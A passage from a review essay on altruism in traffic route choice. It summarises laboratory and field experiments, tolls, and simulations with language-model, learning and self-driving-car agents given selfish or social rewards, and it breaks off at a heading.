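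The players lost much more through poor coordination. In every group, the number of players on the side road kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.5 and 1.9. By the game's formulas, a group loses about 15 points a round to fluctuations of this size, some fifteen times what it could have gained by moving from a steady equilibrium to the optimum. Players who changed roads more often also tended to earn less. Selten and colleagues classified 44 per cent of players as direct responders, who tended to switch after a bad round. Another 14 per cent tended to switch after a good round, apparently because they expected it to attract a crowd. Showing players the travel times on both roads made the fluctuations a little smaller.

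*A Route Choice Experiment with an Efficient Toll* (Hartman, 2012) used a game closer to Pigou's. A highway always took 20 minutes, and a bridge took 9 minutes plus one for each driver on it. Each minute cost a player 10 points, or 20 cents. With 18 players, there is an equilibrium in which 11 take the bridge and everyone travels for 20 minutes, so the bridge saves nobody any time. Total travel time is lowest when five or six take the bridge.

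Ten groups, one of them with 17 players, played 20 rounds without a toll. On average, 10.88 players used the bridge and a trip took 20.2 minutes, slightly longer than if the bridge had been closed. Groups that reached the equilibrium rarely stayed there. One group had 11 players on the bridge in its third round, but eight players switched routes in the fourth, leaving 15 on the bridge.

Players in this game could help others at almost no loss to themselves. With 11 players on the bridge, one who moved to the highway would still take 20 minutes and would save the other ten a minute each, worth two dollars to them in total. If all players gave others the same positive weight, however small, no more than ten would use the bridge at equilibrium. Nine of the ten groups averaged more than ten players on the bridge.

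Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2009), in *Network architecture and traffic flows*, tested improvements to both kinds of network. In a game like Hartman's, a faster bridge saves time only until more drivers switch to it. If the bridge took 7 minutes plus one per driver, 13 players would use it and everyone would again take 20 minutes. In the experiments, players' adjustments undermined the short-term gains from such an improvement, and on Braess-type networks they added to the loss. Traffic was close to equilibrium overall, with systematic deviations. A simple model in which players repeat choices that have worked well reproduced their main features.

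### Looking for concern in the averages

The four games whose costs are listed above differ greatly in how well they can detect altruism. The last column of the table, calculated from each game's costs, gives the weight above which a player would leave the selfish equilibrium.

| Game (18 players) | Selfish equilibrium | Optimum | Observed average | Weight needed to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues, drivers on the side road | 6 | 7 | 5.98 and 6.06 | 0.75 |
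| Hartman without toll, drivers on the bridge | 11 | 5 or 6 | 10.88 | above 0 |
| Rapoport and colleagues, drivers on the old routes | 0 | 14 to 16 | fell slowly towards 0 | 0.18 |
| Gisches and Rapoport, drivers on the old routes | 0 | 16 to 18 | 2.2 and 3.1 in the last ten rounds | 0.09 |

These weights are based on the assumption that all players are alike, but a minority of altruists may not show up in averages. In Hartman's game, seven players take the highway at the selfish equilibrium. If seven of the 18 were full altruists and always took the highway, the other 11 would take the bridge and the result would look the same. Such a minority is easier to detect in the Braess games, because selfish players there have no reason to use the old routes.

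In the last ten rounds with the links, Gisches and Rapoport found an average of 2.2 players on the old routes in the fully informed groups and 3.1 in the others. If every player had the same altruism weight of about a tenth, roughly two would use the old routes at equilibrium, so even if concern for others were the only reason players used them, that concern would be weak. Of the 90 players in the fully informed groups, 43 never used an old route in those ten rounds, 17 did so once or twice, and 30 did so more often. Gisches and Rapoport suggest in a footnote that these 30 may have been trying to show the others how everyone could earn more.

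Players may have chosen the old routes for reasons other than altruism. A player choosing among the six routes at random would pick an old one two times out of three, so slow learners would often take the old routes too, and the number doing so would fall with practice, as it did. Risk-averse players would also favor the old routes, because half of each had a fixed cost regardless of crowding. Hartman's highway was safer than his bridge in the same way, so cautious players and altruists would both have preferred it.

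The decline over time doesn't settle the matter either. Some people are willing to sacrifice only if others do the same, and they would stop as others left the old routes. To separate these motives, an experimenter could vary how much a player's choice harms the others while keeping the player's own payoffs fixed. Selten, Hartman, and Gisches and Rapoport did not do this. The results of Hartman and of Gisches and Rapoport do rule out a strong concern for others shared by nearly everyone, but Selten's game could not have detected one.

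The stakes were also low. In Selten's game, 200 rounds at the optimum would have earned a group only 3 marks more than 200 rounds at equilibrium, or about 17 pfennigs per player. It's hard to say which way this biases the results. Players may be more generous when a sacrifice costs them only a few cents, but they may also see little point in working out how to help strangers who would gain just as little.

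### Taking turns

Over many rounds, drivers can take turns making the longer trips that an optimum usually requires. If the two drivers from the first section alternate between the narrow road and the wide one, each averages 45 minutes instead of an hour.

In *How individuals learn to take turns*, Helbing, Schonhof and colleagues studied a repeated route choice game of this kind in the laboratory. The players started close to the selfish equilibrium, but after many rounds they often began to take turns. Taking turns shared the good road fairly and was compatible with the optimum.

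Selfish players can sustain this kind of turn-taking if they meet the same partners again, because everyone gains from it, so it is not evidence of altruism. Hartman's groups could have done it too. If a different six players used the bridge each round, everyone would average 18.3 minutes instead of 20. A player who took the bridge out of turn would save 4 minutes once, but would lose 1.7 minutes in every later round if the others then stopped taking turns. Waiting would therefore save more time if at least three rounds remained afterward.

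No group of 18 seems to have managed to take turns. Players who can't talk have no way to agree on who goes first, and they can't tell a player who goes out of turn from one who is switching at random. City commuters face the same difficulty with thousands of strangers, so we can learn only a limited amount about traffic from laboratory experiments in which two people take turns.

A navigation service could coordinate drivers' route choices. Klein and Ben-Elia, in *Emergence of cooperative route-choice*, designed a laboratory experiment in which self-interested players on a two-road network receive route recommendations that produce the optimum if everyone follows them. Klein, Levy and Ben-Elia (2018), in *An agent-based model of the emergence of cooperation*, explored the idea with simulated drivers.

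### Adding a toll

After the first 20 rounds, Hartman charged 60 points to cross the bridge, equivalent to six minutes of travel. The average number of bridge users fell from 10.88 to 5.65, and the average trip fell from 20.2 minutes to 18.5. The new average was 1.0 per cent above the minimum, compared with 10.2 per cent before. Groups reached the lowest possible total travel time in 48.5 per cent of rounds with the toll and in 2 per cent without it.

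When the optimal six players use the bridge, each delays the other five by a minute. Players almost ignored this delay until a toll charged them for it, and then they responded nearly in full. The toll rounds came second in every session, so practice may have contributed, but the response was fast. In one group, the number on the bridge in the first four toll rounds was 13, 8, 7 and 7.

The toll did not make the players better off. The average trip cost 202 points without it and about 204 with it, including 19 in toll payments. The value of the time saved went entirely to the toll collector, as theory predicts for a road like this one. Drivers would gain only if the authority returned the money, for example as an equal payment to everyone.

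Hartman's setting also favored tolls in another way. Every player lost exactly 10 points a minute, which removed the problem that people with different incomes respond differently to the same charge. The toll was also on the right road. Pickhardt and Meinhold, in *Road Pricing and Access Burden Avoidance*, compared a network without tolls, one with a toll that produces the effects of Braess's paradox, and one with the highest toll that avoids them. The toll that produced the paradox's effects created an excess burden, a loss beyond the toll payments.

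### Asking drivers to take the slower route

Instead of charging drivers, an authority can ask them to take a longer route for everyone's benefit. Giving drivers more information about the roads is not enough, because they may use it for their own benefit. In *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox*, 12 groups of 12 paid players chose routes with and without information during the trip, on a network where theory predicts that the information raises total travel costs. The information raised costs significantly in 11 of the groups.

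Much of the evidence on requests comes from surveys. One Dutch questionnaire asked 211 people who drove to work at least occasionally to imagine that their usual route took 28 minutes and that the local road authority suggested an alternative 3 or 7 minutes longer. Respondents were more willing to accept the shorter detour, and more willing when the aim was to reduce congestion than when it was to improve safety or lower emissions. A message that explained the reason for the request was more effective than a recommendation alone.

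The questionnaire also measured concern for others directly by asking respondents to divide hypothetical sums of money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. Those who divided the money cooperatively were more likely to accept the detour. Older respondents were more willing to accept it than younger ones, which suggests that experiments with students may understate how much ordinary commuters would do for others.

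Vosough and Roncoli (2024) list eight studies in which fewer drivers follow such advice the more time it adds to their trips. *Investigating the compliance of travelers with the recommendation of socially desirable alternatives* confirms the pattern and reports that an explicit advice message works better than extra information alone. But the advice message was about congestion and the information was about emissions, so the difference may come from the goal rather than the wording.

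All these surveys ask people what they would do in a hypothetical situation, so respondents face no consequences for saying yes. Dixit, Ortmann and colleagues (2017) argue for paid experiments for this reason. Large field studies would be better still, but are often too expensive.

Besides the questionnaire, the Dutch research included a field experiment in Enschede, which shows how large the difference can be. For five weeks in early 2017, an app sent 28 commuters route advice 15 minutes before they usually left for work. On two days a week, it suggested a detour of 2 to 7 minutes to relieve congestion, and on the other days it recommended their usual route. The app recorded which way they went and then asked them why.

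| Question or observation | Share taking the detour |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire, comparable messages | 57% |
| Participants asked at least a month beforehand | 41% |
| The same group on the road | 31% |

Even 31 per cent may overstate the effect of the request. When the app recommended the usual route, participants still went another way 12 per cent of the time, so some of those who took the detour might have done so anyway. People who had said beforehand that they would take the detour did so in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for the others, so stated intentions partly predicted behaviour. The experiment had too few participants to show whether the length of the detour or a person's attitude to others made a difference.

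Participants who took the detour mostly said that they wanted to improve traffic conditions. Those who refused gave many reasons, including that they disliked the other route, saw no heavy traffic on their own, or doubted that one car would change anything. Nobody said that they did not want to contribute. The doubt about one car was reasonable, because the other drivers received no advice and the participants could not have noticed any benefit. In a laboratory group of 18, each player's choice visibly changes the others' travel times, so laboratory players have better reason than real commuters to think that a sacrifice matters.

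In a much larger trial in Amsterdam, about 20,000 participants followed 50 per cent of the advice they received on the road, which the evaluators considered high, according to *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial*. But the service aimed to shorten each driver's own trip while accounting for its effect on others, so following the advice did not necessarily require a sacrifice. The possible gains also depend on the network. Van Essen (2018) estimated that social routing could cut total travel time by 3.6 per cent on a large real road network, far less than the saving from Hartman's toll on his two roads.

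None of these experiments compared a toll with a request using the same people on the same roads. Hartman made no appeals, and the Enschede app charged no toll. In an earlier laboratory study, Djavadian and colleagues offered points as well as advice, and 21 to 28 per cent of travellers complied. Compliance in Enschede was similar, which the researchers there took as a sign that small rewards may add little. But the two studies differed in their routes, detours and participants, so the comparison is weak.

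Hartman's game gives an idea of how many people a request would have to persuade to reduce travel time. At the selfish equilibrium, seven of the 18 players use the highway. If a request persuaded six players, about the share that took the detour in Enschede, to use the highway in every round, the others would adjust until seven players again used it, and total travel time would not change. If nine complied, the other nine would use the bridge and the average trip would fall from 20 minutes to 19. Reaching the minimum of 18.3 minutes would require 12 players, two thirds of the group, to use the highway even though the bridge was five minutes faster.

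## Experiments with learning agents and language models

Experimenters cannot set how much a student in a laboratory cares about the other players, but they can specify a software agent's goal, either as an instruction to a language model or as the reward that a learning program tries to maximise. They then observe where traffic settles. This should make altruism easier to study in software agents than in people. In practice, much of what these experiments measure is how well the agents learn, and some rewards that researchers call social include almost no concern for others.

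### Language models on the Braess network

Goodyear and colleagues had 18 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o, play the two games that Rapoport and colleagues had used with students. Each game lasted 40 rounds, and the prompt closely followed the students' instructions. At the selfish equilibrium, each agent's cost is again 300 without the free link and 360 with it, when everyone uses the link. The lowest possible average cost with the link is about 298, when two to four agents use it.

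GPT-4o keeps no memory between calls, so every prompt has to describe the earlier rounds. Goodyear and colleagues tried eight descriptions, which combined three choices. An agent saw either the full transcript of its past exchanges or a summary of the results. It saw either its payoffs or its regret in each round, which is how many more points its best route would have earned. It also saw either everyone's routes or only its own. The table gives the average number of agents on the link.

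| What the agent learned about past rounds | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's routes, own payoffs | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own routes, own payoffs | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's routes, own regrets | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own routes, own regrets | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The students averaged 14.8 on the link, and two standard learning algorithms averaged 13.8 and 13.9. Results from the same model and instruction ranged from close to the optimum to almost exactly the selfish equilibrium, depending on how the prompt described the past.

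The 4.7 in the top row probably doesn't reflect cooperation. If the average numbers on the three routes had held in every round, each agent's cost would have been about 298. But the agents moved in crowds, and the number on each old route typically differed from its average by six or seven. (Goodyear and colleagues label these figures standard errors, but their size fits variation from round to round.) Swings of that size raise the average cost to about 349, which eliminates most of the saving. Agents with full transcripts also moved in crowds on the network without the link, where only about 15 per cent of them were on the emptier route, compared with about 40 per cent of agents with summaries. When 15 agents take one route and three take the other, the average cost is 340 instead of 300.

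Goodyear and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that those with full transcripts often reacted only to the latest round. Some followed the crowd onto a route when they should have expected it to be busy. Goodyear and colleagues call these observations anecdotal.

The experiments measure how close play comes to equilibrium, and by that measure summaries and regrets are improvements. Whether they help the group depends on the network. Steadier play saves everybody points when there is no link, but when there is one, a regret measures what the agent lost by not making the selfish choice. Three of the four descriptions that gave regrets led almost every agent onto the link, at an average cost of about 353 to 358.

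The prompt also told each agent to maximise its own payoff. The experiment therefore shows how reliably GPT-4o followed a selfish instruction, but it can't show how much weight the model would give to others' payoffs without one. Goodyear and colleagues used a version from August 2024 and suggest repeating the work with models that reason at length before they answer, which may well handle a transcript better.

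### A language model as judge

In some earlier simulations, language models decided each day how to change their routes, and the traffic often failed to settle. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) gives the model a smaller role. One model represents a whole group of similar travellers and tracks the share that takes each route. Each day it reads how the trips went and marks the routes the group should use more. A fixed formula then raises the shares of those routes by a step that shrinks over time.

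The tests used three networks, including the Sioux Falls network from the first section. Traffic settled quickly near the selfish equilibrium, while simulations that left the whole decision to the language model stayed unstable. Where the traffic settled is better evidence that the model judged the routes sensibly than the fact that it settled, because a shrinking step size forces any process to slow down.

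The travellers in these simulations are self-interested by design, so Sun and Li's results aren't direct evidence about altruism. The results show, however, that language models can depart from the theorems' assumptions in other ways. When Sun and Li added a toll road that was worse than an existing one, more travellers chose the existing road, whereas in a congestion game an unused road cannot change anybody's choice.

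### Fast and slow learners

Agents can also differ in how quickly they learn. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated 200 commuters travelling from two starting points to the same destination. The commuters use Q-learning, a simple method in which an agent keeps an estimate of each route's value and corrects it after every trip. The learning rate sets the size of the correction. Michailidis and colleagues divide the expected total cost at each moment by the optimal total cost and call the result the price of learning.

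On a Braess network with two starting points, two groups of commuters with equal learning rates ended up with a total travel time between the optimum and the equilibrium, and neither group did better than the other for long. When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, its trips were shorter throughout, but the total travel time was about the same. The comparison with the optimum is less secure than the comparison between groups, because Michailidis and colleagues put the lowest possible total at 300, while the delays they state for each road imply 350.

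They also modelled the Amsterdam metro before its North–South line opened, with that line, and with a possible further line between the west of the city and Amstel station. The selfish equilibrium is optimal in all three versions, so altruism could not improve on it, and any lasting inefficiency comes from learning. Commuters with equal learning rates eventually reached the equilibrium, but those with very unequal rates took thousands of rounds, and on the network with the further line some combinations of rates never reached it. That line lowers the total cost at equilibrium from 7,349 to 6,648, so a planner who looked only at the equilibrium would overestimate its benefit to these commuters.

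### Cars trained on different rewards

Researchers have been training self-driving cars to consider others for some years. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) does this for manoeuvres in which cars get in each other's way, using a reward that combines a car's own interest with a social one. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) does it for route choice.

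Akman and colleagues simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, each with three possible routes. For the first 1,000 simulated days, all the drivers were simulated humans who followed a standard model of how people learn routes. Then self-driving cars replaced 377 of them and learned for 3,000 days while the remaining humans' habits stayed fixed. For the last 2,000 days, both groups learned. All the self-driving cars had the same reward in each experiment, and every experiment was run three times. The table compares travel times at the end with those before the self-driving cars arrived, so a minus sign means faster trips.

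| What the cars try to do | Cars | Humans | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten their own trip (selfish) | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Shorten their own trip and the fleet's average (collaborative) | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten their own trip and everyone's average (social) | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Shorten their own trip and lengthen the humans' (competitive) | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Shorten everyone's average (altruistic) | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
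| Lengthen the humans' average (malicious) | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The top four rows are nearly identical because their rewards are nearly the same. The social reward puts half the weight on the car's own time and half on the average time of all vehicles that set off within five minutes of it. That is about 200 vehicles, since 1,200 set off in an hour. Each of the others therefore gets 1/200 of the second half, and another driver's minute counts for about 1/201 of the car's own. As with Chen and Kempe's weights in the first section, the reward looks like half altruism but corresponds to an altruism weight of about 0.005. In the collaborative and competitive rewards, too, another driver's minute typically counts for less than 2 per cent of the car's own.

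The altruistic reward corresponds to full altruism, since it gives a car's own travel time the same weight as anyone else's. Yet it made the cars' trips almost a quarter longer and barely helped the humans. The altruistic cars therefore failed to minimise total travel time, because they could have matched the selfish fleet by taking the same routes.

The likely reason is that the reward gave the cars very little information. If a car takes a route that is a minute slower, the average over 200 vehicles rises by only 0.3 seconds. The other cars are changing routes at the same time, which changes the average by much more, so a car can hardly tell whether its choice was good. The humans may have made things worse in the last phase by moving onto roads that the cars had left, as selfish drivers do in the three-road example. On one pair of origin and destination, some humans did switch to a route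 that had become more attractive. But the humans gained only 0.3 per cent overall, so most of the time the cars lost did not save the humans any time.

Each car has a neural network that predicts the reward for each route. Learning converged only in the sense that the altruistic cars' prediction errors fell steadily to a low level, but their actual rewards improved less steadily than in any other experiment. These cars learned to predict an average that they hardly influenced. The selfish cars had better trips, even though their predictions were noisier.

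The same six rewards are available in *RouteRL* (2025), a later simulator with eleven road networks.

### Rewards based on the delay a car causes

A better signal isolates the delay caused by a single car. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, simulate each day twice, with and without one of the cars, keeping everyone else's route the same. The difference in the others' travel times is the delay that car caused, and it is included in the car's reward.

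The main test has 22 drivers, ten of whom switch to self-driving cars, and two routes. Cars on the shorter route must give way at a junction, while those on the slightly longer one have priority. Each driver and the group as a whole do best if all 22 take the shorter route. Selfish cars didn't learn this within the training period. Under three learning methods, their trips ended up taking 62 to 66 seconds and the humans' 62 to 70. When the cars' rewards also included the social term, their trips took 57 to 60 seconds and the humans' 51 or 52.

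Because the selfish equilibrium is already the optimum here, the social term had no conflict between a car and the rest to resolve, but it helped the cars learn. On the real road network of Saint-Arnoult, where the equilibrium and the optimum differ, ten cars among 111 drivers reduced the total travel time by 0.02 per cent, from 27,494 seconds to 27,489. This change is much smaller than the variation between runs with selfish cars. In both tests, the social term also increases little for large delays, so a car that delays somebody by 20 seconds is penalised hardly more than one that delays them by two.

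*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (Psarou, Rams and colleagues, 2026) drops the flattening. A car's reward is minus the sum of its own travel time and β times the delay, in seconds, that it causes all others. The others' travel times without the car do not depend on the car's route, so β is exactly the altruism weight α of the earlier sections.

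Psarou and colleagues used the networks of Ingolstadt, with 1,035 drivers, and Provins, with 523, and gave each driver four routes. Humans learned for 300 days, then self-driving cars replaced some of them and trained for 10,000 days. The researchers then measured travel times over 100 days without further learning. The next table shows the results for Ingolstadt with 40 per cent self-driving cars, averaged over three runs. Again, a minus sign means faster trips than before the self-driving cars arrived.

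| Cars with a weight of 0.1 | Humans | These cars | Selfish cars | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.7% | | −3.7% | −0.5% |
| All | +1.1% | −3.8% | | −0.9% |
| The 50% with most influence on traffic | +1.2% | −3.5% | −4.1% | −0.8% |
| The 10% with most influence on traffic | +1.5% | +0.2% | −4.2% | −0.6% |
| 10% at random | +1.6% | −3.5% | −3.8% | −0.5% |

The humans' gain of 0.6 percentage points is small but clear, since it is about three times the variation between runs. Psarou and colleagues also report that the cars are better off with the social term. In Ingolstadt the cars gained 0.05 points, with a variation between runs of about 0.7, so it is safer to say that a weight of 0.1 did not hurt the fleet. Humans were still worse off than before the cars arrived.

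When the weight rose to 0.2, the humans gained another 0.1 points, but the cars lost 1.3 and traffic as a whole lost 0.5, leaving it slightly slower than with a selfish fleet. At 0.5 the total was even worse. This is surprising, because the harm from partial altruism that Brown proved cannot explain it. That harm requires selfish drivers who take the space that altruists leave, but these humans kept choosing from the same fixed habits, so their traffic is simply a load on the roads. If the cars were tiny and the delay on each road depended only on its own traffic, Milchtaich's comparison of two weights would apply to the fleet, and a higher weight could never make the total worse.

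Either the simulation breaks those conditions or the cars didn't learn to maximize their rewards, and both are plausible. In simulated city traffic, queues at one junction can hold up vehicles on other roads. A higher weight makes more of the reward depend on a sum over a thousand other trips, which may be hard to learn from. Psarou and colleagues don't distinguish between these explanations.

Because the habits are fixed, the results could also change once people respond. Two papers use equilibrium models in which people do respond. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) derive conditions under which a fully altruistic fleet lowers, raises or does not change total travel time. In *When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, Wang, He and Li (2026) find that on motorway stretches where entering and leaving traffic cross, a fleet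 routed for everyone's benefit cuts delay only when its share of traffic passes certain thresholds.

### Whether the concern for others lasts

In all the experiments with self-driving cars, the reward includes a concern for others for as long as the cars learn. Psarou and colleagues stopped the learning before they measured travel times, so the cars' behaviour could not drift. Akman and colleagues let their cars go on learning, but with the reward unchanged. Neither group removed the concern for others from the reward after training to see whether the behaviour would last. There is little reason to expect it would, since the same learning method with a selfish reward leads to selfish routes.

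Owners might want to remove the altruistic weight from their cars. When the most influential tenth of the cars in Ingolstadt had the weight, their trips became slightly longer than before automation, while the other cars' trips became 4.2 per cent shorter. Psarou and colleagues do not report how the same cars would have done without the weight, so part of that gap may come from the trips those cars had to make. When every car had the weight, no owner could see a selfish car doing better, though each might still have saved time by removing it.

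The evidence on giving language models preferences comes from games other than congestion games. Sun and Li describe experiments from 2023 in which Fulin Guo had GPT-4 play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. The players cooperated when the prompts told both to value cooperation. When one player had a selfish prompt, both mostly defected.

An altruism weight would not produce this pattern in a single round. In the usual payoffs, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. A player with altruism weight α cooperates with a defector if 5α > 1 + α, which requires α > 1/4, and with a cooperator if 3 + 3α > 5, which requires α > 2/3. A linear altruist is therefore more willing to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, because the defector gains more from it. GPT-4 was more willing to cooperate with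 a cooperator. Its prompt seems to have produced something closer to reciprocity, which the theorems on altruism do not cover.

Other results for two-player games are mixed. Goodyear and colleagues mention one experiment in which GPT-4 was particularly unforgiving and another in which Meta's Llama 2 cooperated more readily than people do. Sun and Li note that GPT-4 rarely discovered how to take turns in a game where each player prefers a different meeting point. Two drivers who share Pigou's roads would also need to take turns to reach the optimum fairly.

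These results can't safely be applied to roads, because an agent in a two-player game knows who let it down and can respond to that player, while a driver among 18 can respond only by changing its own route, which affects everybody. In a congestion game, Goodyear and colleagues found that changing only the description of past rounds moved the number of GPT-4o agents on the link across nearly the whole range between the optimal and the selfish number. An altruistic preference installed by instruction would have to withstand an influence of that size.

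The Braess game would make a good test, because the altruists' temptation to act selfishly is easy to calculate. Suppose nine of the 18 agents are instructed to minimise the total cost, and the other nine to minimise their own. The selfish agents all take the link, at a cost of 270 each. The altruists should stay on the old routes, with five on one at a cost of 350 each and four on the other at 340. The average cost falls from 360 to 308, and even the altruists do better than if everyone were selfish. But every round they learn that their cost was at least 70 higher than that of the selfish agents, and an agent on the busier old route could save 70 at once by taking the link. If GPT-4's reciprocity in the Prisoner's Dilemma carries over, its altruists would start to leave the old routes after a few rounds, and the average would rise back towards 360.

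## Tolls and built-in altruism compared

A charge on the link in the Braess game would remove the altruists' temptation to use it, because the link would no longer be the cheaper route. Anyone who runs a road, server or data link that AI agents crowd can either charge each agent for the delay it causes others or rely on developers to build agents that take this delay into account unprompted. If every agent is tiny and responds fully, both methods lead to the same equilibria. They differ in what they require, who can get round them, and what happens when some agents do not respond.

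### The best case for each

Built-in altruism needs no payments, so it works where nobody can charge a toll. Examples include a public website that thousands of agents query without an account, and motorway lanes, where a toll on each lane change would be hard to collect. Wang and colleagues found that human drivers' selfish lane choices missed the optimum in every configuration they tested, so they use altruistic cars to control traffic. An altruistic agent also considers others whenever it uses a resource, even one that no authority has thought of pricing, and its owner keeps the money a toll would take.

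Tolls work better than built-in altruism when nobody knows or controls what the agents want. An agent that must pay for a crowded road has a reason to avoid it, whatever goal its developer gave it. Anyone can see the charge, and an authority can change it within minutes, while changing an altruism weight means updating every agent. Tolls can also share the gains more evenly. At the optimum on Pigou's roads, altruists on the wide road take an hour and those on the narrow road half an hour. If selfish drivers instead pay a toll worth half an hour on the narrow road, and the authority divides the revenue equally among all drivers, each refund is worth a quarter of an hour. Everyone is then as well off as with a 45-minute trip and no toll.

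Both methods need an estimate of the delay that one more user causes. A toll authority can make this estimate once for each road and correct it by watching how traffic responds when the toll changes. Altruistic agents must make the estimate themselves or get it from somebody else. *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (2021) studies vehicles that rely on local information without central coordination. The conditions it derives indicate that altruism always improves traffic when altruistic vehicles are abundant. It also derives the altruism weight that minimises the worst-case total delay when vehicles' estimates are inaccurate.

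### Agents that ignore the price

A toll works only on agents that care about paying it. An AI agent told to fetch data as fast as possible, with an account that pays all fees automatically, behaves as if there were no toll. When other users leave a tolled resource, such agents take their place, just as selfish drivers take the space that altruists leave. The perversity index, which Brown uses to measure the harm from partial altruism, originally measured the risk from tolls.

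Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, use the network with the closed route from an earlier section as an example. Marginal-cost tolls that half the drivers ignore do the same harm there as altruism in half the drivers. They then consider all tolls that depend only on a road's own latency and traffic. They prove that if some drivers may be almost indifferent to money, any such toll that improves the price of anarchy over all networks must increase total delay on at least one of them. A toll and an altruism weight have the same effect on drivers who each make up a negligible share of traffic, so populations of agents with unequal altruism weights may have the same problem.

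Harmless tolls do exist on parallel roads, and Brown and Marden show that they are all variants of the marginal-cost toll. The best variant is scaled to the drivers most sensitive to money, so those drivers act like full altruists and the others like partial ones.

An authority can also make unequal drivers behave more alike by charging much more. Suppose it charges κ times each road's whole marginal cost, and a driver counts each unit of toll as s hours of delay. The driver then perceives a cost of

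ℓ(x) + sκ(ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x)).

Dividing the driver's cost by 1 + sκ does not change the driver's preferences, and it gives the perceived cost of an altruist with weight α = sκ/(1 + sκ). With κ = 1, drivers with s = 1 and s = 1/4 behave like altruists with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. With κ = 12, the weights are 0.92 and 0.75. As κ grows, every driver who cares about money at all comes close to behaving like a full altruist, while drivers who don't care about money still ignore the toll. Brown and Marden mention earlier work on a mechanism that achieves optimal routing with large tolls. Such tolls would be hard to defend, though, because with κ = 12, a driver with s = 1 on Pigou's roads would pay the equivalent of about twelve hours for a trip of an hour or less.

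### The owner's temptation

Altruism has a different weakness, because an agent's owner may prefer a selfish one. At the optimum on Pigou's roads, a full altruist on the wide road takes an hour. If its owner replaced it with a selfish agent, that agent would take the narrow road and finish the trip in half an hour. A toll worth half an hour on the narrow road removes this gain, because the selfish agent's travel time and toll then add up to the equivalent of an hour.

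Without a toll, owners of altruistic cars always have a reason to switch to selfish ones. If all the cars are altruistic and take turns on the two roads, each averages 45 minutes, and a selfish car would save 15 minutes by always taking the narrow road. If only half are altruistic, they all take the wide road, and each owner could save 30 minutes by switching. If a quarter are altruistic, the narrow road is more crowded and the saving falls to 15 minutes. The saving disappears only when no altruists are left, and then every trip takes an hour.

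In Psarou and colleagues' simulations of traffic in Provins, raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 gradually reduced the self-driving fleet's travel-time advantage over human drivers, until both groups' times were near the average for all traffic. An altruistic designer would want this result, but someone who bought a self-driving car to get home sooner might not.

*Aligned with Whom?* (2022), which concerns this difference between an AI system's direct goals and its social goals, argues that successful delegation requires an agent whose goals are close enough to those of the person it acts for and that has enough discretion to pursue them. An altruism weight makes the agent's goals less like its owner's, but this can still be good for owners as a group. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) separates the game that the agents play, with their own payoffs, from the resulting game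 for the people they act for. On Pigou's roads, fully altruistic agents produce the lowest total cost for their owners, although each owner would do better with a selfish agent.

Owners may also mislead their agents instead of replacing them. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, studied people who use learning agents in repeated interactions such as online auctions. They found that users generally have an incentive to misreport their parameters to their agents, and that the outcomes can differ greatly from what the standard analysis predicts. If an altruistic agent learns from its owner how urgent a trip is, the owner can get a shorter trip by always claiming to be in a hurry.

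A planner could pay owners to accept longer trips. In *Altruistic Autonomy*, Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018) modelled incentives of this kind for users of self-driving cars on parallel roads. In their traffic simulations, average delay was four times as high in the worst selfish equilibrium as in the best equilibrium with altruistic cars. Part of the gap may come from comparing a worst equilibrium with a best one. On Pigou's roads, a payment worth half an hour for each trip on the wide road has the same effect on route choice as the toll on the narrow road, but the planner has to fund the payment.

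### Would people choose an altruistic agent?

The research on this question uses bargaining and group games rather than route choice. In the collective-risk dilemma, a common design, members of a group risk losing their remaining money unless they jointly contribute enough to a common fund. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) finds that people cooperate more when agents play for them. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews this and related experiments, including one in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent. The review suggests that programming an agent in advance works as a commitment, because people cannot change course in anger once they see what others do. Likewise, a commuter might find it easier to set a weight once than to make a sacrifice every morning.

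Most participants in the collective-risk experiment said afterwards that they would prefer to play the game themselves. The review suggests this may be because their gains were very unequal. Altruistic agents on Pigou's roads would also have unequal gains unless they took turns.

The 2021 paper, however, cites a comparison of more than 90 experiments in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present, and often managed to exploit them. According to the review, delegation can also lead to more selfish behaviour and even cheating. Human drivers might therefore exploit altruistic cars more readily than they would altruistic people.

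Social pressure could favour altruistic agents. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged an unfair division of money less appropriate when a machine made it on somebody's behalf than when a person did. But people who disapprove of selfish cars may still buy one.

Owners may also not know what they are choosing. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) finds that people project human preferences, and their own, onto AI systems, and its model shows that this can distort their decisions about delegation. In the same model, an agent that is biased and not adapted to its user can still choose much better than a person who finds the problem hard to understand. Similarly, a navigation agent with information good enough to save its owner ten minutes could give up three of them for other drivers and still be worth using, although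 a selfish agent with equally good information would save the owner all ten.

### Checking a hidden weight

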